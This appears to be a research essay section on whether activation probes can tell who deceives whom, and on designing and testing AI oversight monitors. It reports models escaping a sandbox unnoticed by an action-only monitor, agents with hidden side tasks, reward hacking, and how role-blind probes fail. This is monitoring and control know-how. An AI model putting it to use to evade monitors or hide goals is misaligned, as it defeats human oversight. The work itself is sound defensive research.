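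### Does the workspace hold roles?

Dawlah and colleagues tested this on three open models. They split each activation into a workspace part, built from up to 16 lens directions, and a remainder. They then trained linear probes to decode a person's role from each part, and from a random 16-dimensional subspace for comparison. These are the accuracies at the last token of the sentence, where guessing scores 50 per cent:

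| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Almost all the readable role information lies outside the workspace. The workspace part does slightly worse than random directions, although the comparison is a little uneven because the random subspace is fixed while the 16 lens directions change with each sentence.

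More flexible probes didn't help. A quadratic probe on the workspace part at the person's own token scored 52 per cent for Qwen and 45 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, below the same probe on the random subspace. This is limited evidence, because the probe used only 2,048 randomly chosen products, out of about 13 million for Qwen. Varying the penalty on large weights raised the workspace score to 64.5 per cent at best, but the random subspace then reached at least 67.8 per cent.

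It might also matter when the activations are read. Gurnee and colleagues found that a word such as "adjective" entered the workspace when they asked the model for the part of speech, but not when the model only had to use that information to predict the next word. Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after the sentence, and they read tokens that the model had processed before it reached the question. Roles might enter the workspace later, at the question. A monitor that reads ordinary text would have the same problem, but one that asks the model questions might not.

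Probes on the full activation transferred only weakly to unseen pairs of people. Probes on the workspace part hardly transferred, scoring 51.0 to 52.4 per cent at the person's own token. At the end of the sentence, probes on every source scored below chance, so Dawlah and colleagues attribute those scores to their probing setup.

### Steering and removing the workspace

A second experiment tested whether a role direction could change the binding. The researchers mainly used the average gradient of the model's answer, the direction that most increases the score of "doctor" relative to the other person when the model is asked who did the treating. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing along this direction raised the log-odds of the answer by 0.94, pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, and pushing in a random direction had almost no effect.

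That could happen just because the push made "doctor" a more likely answer in general, so they also measured the gap between sentences with the doctor as agent and sentences with the doctor as patient. In their worked example, the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" average 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that favours "doctor" equally in both leaves the gap unchanged. If the push changes the binding, pushing towards "agent" should mostly affect the patient sentences, pushing towards "patient" should mostly affect the agent sentences, and both should shrink the gap. The binding score is the average reduction in the gap.

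The results for Gemma-3-27B-IT include a control that pushes along the direction of somebody who isn't in the sentence, such as a chef:

| Strength of push | Shift in the answer's log-odds | Binding score | Binding score, absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.33 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.65 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.26 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

The scores are negative, so the gap grew slightly, and it grew about as much when the push concerned an absent chef. Without this control, the gap's steady growth as the push got stronger might have looked like an effect on binding. The other two models also showed no sign of such an effect, and on Qwen the push didn't reliably steer the answer either.

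The workspace may still play a part in binding despite this null result. To check their editing method, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the lens components of two people, which should have made the other person a more likely answer. The probability rose by at most 0.0048, far below the minimum of 0.05 they had set, so the check failed on all three models. They accept that their pushes may have been too weak. They edited one layer at one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their successful swaps at every token. The gradient direction is also questionable because it combines examples of both roles and captures what changes the answer, which may not be what encodes the role.

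The third experiment removed the ten most active lens directions from the activation. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the person's token reduced accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 per cent. The model could still identify which participant matched a professional description in 92 per cent of cases. Removing ten random directions barely reduced accuracy. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

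Qwen showed no comparable damage. Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify because, although its accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 per cent, its accuracy on descriptions also fell, and the two tasks weren't equally difficult to begin with. Dawlah and colleagues count one positive result in three models, but one positive, one negative and one unclear result seems a more accurate count.

The workspace can matter for binding even though a linear probe finds little role information there. Perhaps the model needs the word "doctor" in the workspace to connect it with a role stored elsewhere. For a monitor, the decoding result matters more than the steering result. The decoding result covers short English sentences about two people, at one layer per model for the main figures and a few more layers as a check.

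### Probes in use for oversight

A monitor doesn't have to use the lens, and most activation monitors read the full activation. Interest in activation monitors has grown as other kinds of monitoring have become less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

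A news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs.

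When a model reasons without writing out its reasoning, a text monitor has less to read, but the model's activations are still available. In May 2026, AISI listed probing among developers' oversight techniques but warned that models' internal representations may not remain interpretable.

Google has deployed probes in Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The best probes match a language model that reads the prompt, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combine their scores across tokens. Attackers who adapt to the monitor succeeded nearly as often against the new designs as against the old ones.

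Other probes detect situations or behaviour. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 for identifying conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task.

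The work closest to "who deceives whom" is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. On long coding tasks where some agents had a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best monitor that read the agent's actions.

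They look for deception only in the assistant's answer to a question added after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", rather than wherever it occurs. They supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compare the probe's scores. Because the question is always about the assistant and the probe reads the assistant's answer, the possible liar is always the assistant. Some training examples also have the assistant lie and then admit it, which teaches the probe not to react just because there is a lie earlier in the conversation.

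In another test, two models each denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, and a reader could not have told which from the text. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal more than the text. However, the probes target false statements, so they aren't designed to catch a plan to deceive or a statement that is true but misleading.

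None of these projects seems to have reported a test on role-swapped pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built its training data from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, covering 16 kinds of deception from white lies to forgery. The instructions in each pair differ in whether the assistant should be honest, not in who deceives whom. Kramár and colleagues come closer with "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks. Some defensive requests differ from attacks mainly in whose system is the target, so these examples may partly test roles, but they also differ from attacks in other ways. The FAR.AI tests could usefully add conversations in which an honest assistant talks to a user who is lying.

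### Which targets need roles?

Whether these limits matter depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring should catch. Whether an action is unauthorised depends on who permitted it, so at least one of these targets requires binding.

| Monitoring target | Harmless case with much the same concepts | What the monitor must read |
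|---|---|---|
| The conversation is about making a nerve agent | None, if any discussion should trigger a review | Concepts |
| The stakes are high | None, if any high-stakes conversation counts | Concepts |
| The assistant's reply is false and the assistant knows it | The user makes the same false claim | A concept, read at the assistant's answer |
| The model plans to deceive the user | The user plans to deceive the model | Roles |
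| The model has a hidden goal | The model is reading about another system's hidden goal | Whose goal it is |
| The user wants to break into somebody else's server | The user wants to test their own server | Whose server it is |
| The model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page | The model obeys the same instruction from the user | Who gave the instruction |
| The model approved its own action | A human approved the action | Who gave the approval |

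The third row is an intermediate case, where a role-blind probe may be enough if the researcher can choose a token at which only one party could fill the role. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. They forced its reply to begin with "I" and found words such as "secretly" and "trick" at that token, on ordinary coding requests where nobody else was deceiving anyone. The same words at "I" would be more ambiguous in a conversation about fraud.

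Reading at the assistant's tokens doesn't always solve the problem, because those tokens also carry information about other people. The prior-entity slot in Qwen3-32B is one example. An assistant that summarises a scam for its victim will also represent deception throughout its reply.

### What a role-blind alarm costs

Suppose a company wants to know when its model is deceiving a user, which happens in 100 of its million conversations a day. In another 20,000, someone else is deceiving somebody or the conversation is about deception, as when users ask about suspicious emails or write crime stories. Suppose also that the company's monitor detects the concept of deception in 95 per cent of the conversations that contain it, whoever the deceiver is, and mistakenly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

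The alarm then flags 20,075 conversations: 95 in which the model is deceiving the user, 19,000 in which deception is present but the model isn't deceiving the user, and 980 others. Only about 1 in 211 alarms is correct.

Improving the probe hardly helps. If it detected the concept perfectly, it would flag all 100 real cases along with the 20,000 others. In general, with a fraction π of real cases and a fraction ρ of cases that contain the same concepts in other roles, the share of alarms that are real can't exceed:

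π / (π + ρ)

Here that is 0.5 per cent. Changing the threshold doesn't help either if the probe scores both kinds of deception alike. An evaluation whose negative examples contained no deception would not reveal the problem, since the same alarm would have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent there.

The alarm is still useful as a filter because it cuts the number of conversations that need attention by 98 per cent, keeps 95 per cent of the real cases, and uses almost no computation. The next step is a slower check that can identify roles. The table compares a good check, which keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the others, with a role probe that is right 60 per cent of the time, about the accuracy Dawlah and colleagues found for unseen people.

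| Conversations | Number | Flagged by the alarm | Left after a good check | Left after a 60% probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | 100 | 95 | 86 | 57 |
| Other deception | 20,000 | 19,000 | 950 | 7,600 |
| No deception | 979,900 | 980 | 49 | 392 |
| Share that are real | 0.01% | 0.5% | 7.9% | 0.7% |

The good check multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 0.90/0.05 = 18 and leaves about 1,085 conversations for people or a stronger system to review. The weak probe multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and discards 38 of the 95 real cases.

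Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system of this kind. It uses the probe's score to classify clear cases and sends prompts with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system sent about 8 per cent of prompts to the language model and made fewer errors than either classifier alone. Sending only intermediate scores to the second stage would work badly for role-dependent targets. A role-blind probe may give a report of a scam a very high score because the conversation contains deception, and the report would then never reach the language model, which could clear it. For such targets, every high score should go to the second stage.

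A language model that reads the transcript is the obvious choice for that stage because the text usually makes roles clear, but it can't help much when the transcript doesn't state the relevant plan. Propositional probes could be an alternative for simple facts. Another option is to extend the follow-up questions that Hollinsworth and colleagues use. A monitor could ask both "Are you deceiving the user?" and "Is the user deceiving you?" and compare the probe's scores on the answers. This would make the model represent who is deceiving whom at a known token, but nobody seems to have tested whether the probe would then distinguish the two cases.

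### A test protocol

Role-swapped pairs should be the core of any test. Each party should appear in both roles, early and late in the sentence, in active and passive forms. The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the monitor flags the dangerous sentence but not the harmless one. A role-blind monitor scores 0 because it flags both sentences or neither, and one that flips a coin for each sentence scores 25 per cent. Both would score 50 per cent on ordinary accuracy.

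The test also needs many negative examples. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent negative examples, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 role-swapped texts therefore takes about 3,000 of them with no false alarms. Rewordings of one template don't count as independent examples.

The training set should omit some fillers and include others in only one role. This matters more for named people, files and other AI agents than for "the model" and "the user", which a developer can include in both roles. The user may still appear as "you", "the customer" or "Alice", so the test should also vary how texts refer to the same party.

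Texts with several entities and events can expose a monitor that reads roles but not whole facts. Compare these two sentences:

- The model deceives the developer and the scammer deceives the user.
- The model deceives the user and the scammer deceives the developer.

Both sentences assign the same roles, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Mary, so a monitor that adds up "model as deceiver" and "user as deceived" will flag both.

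Labels can also coincide with something other than the role. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies this problem in truth probes. If the model always answers truthfully in the training texts, a probe can't learn to distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model gives. The paper recommends breaking the link between the meaning of an answer and the symbol that expresses it, and reporting how reliably the model behaved as intended for each true label. For a role probe, "yes" should mean "the model is the deceiver" in half the examples and "the user is the deceiver" in the other half.

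Activation patching between the two members of a pair can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The test should cover several layers and tokens, since the binding may be represented at a different layer or token from the one probed. If patching changes the probe's score but not the model's answer, the probe may still be useful for flagging cases, but there is less reason to trust it when the model or the kind of text changes.

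Any steering test needs controls of the same strength. Dawlah and colleagues' design is a good model, despite its inconclusive result. A random direction shows the effect of any disturbance that size, a direction fitted to shuffled labels reveals quirks of the training texts, and a direction for an absent person reveals effects that don't depend on anyone's role. The researcher also has to show that an edit at that layer and token can change the binding at all. Dawlah and colleagues suggest copying in the full activation from the opposite-role sentence and setting the steering strength relative to that. If even the full copy has no effect, a failed steering attempt there is uninformative.

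The last test should cover the whole system on realistic traffic, including long conversations. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts get past later filters to a human reviewer. In the example above, the alarm catches 95 per cent of the real cases and the good check keeps 90 per cent of those, so about 86 per cent reach a reviewer. A developer could measure this rate by planting role-swapped pairs in the traffic and counting how many of each kind reach a reviewer.
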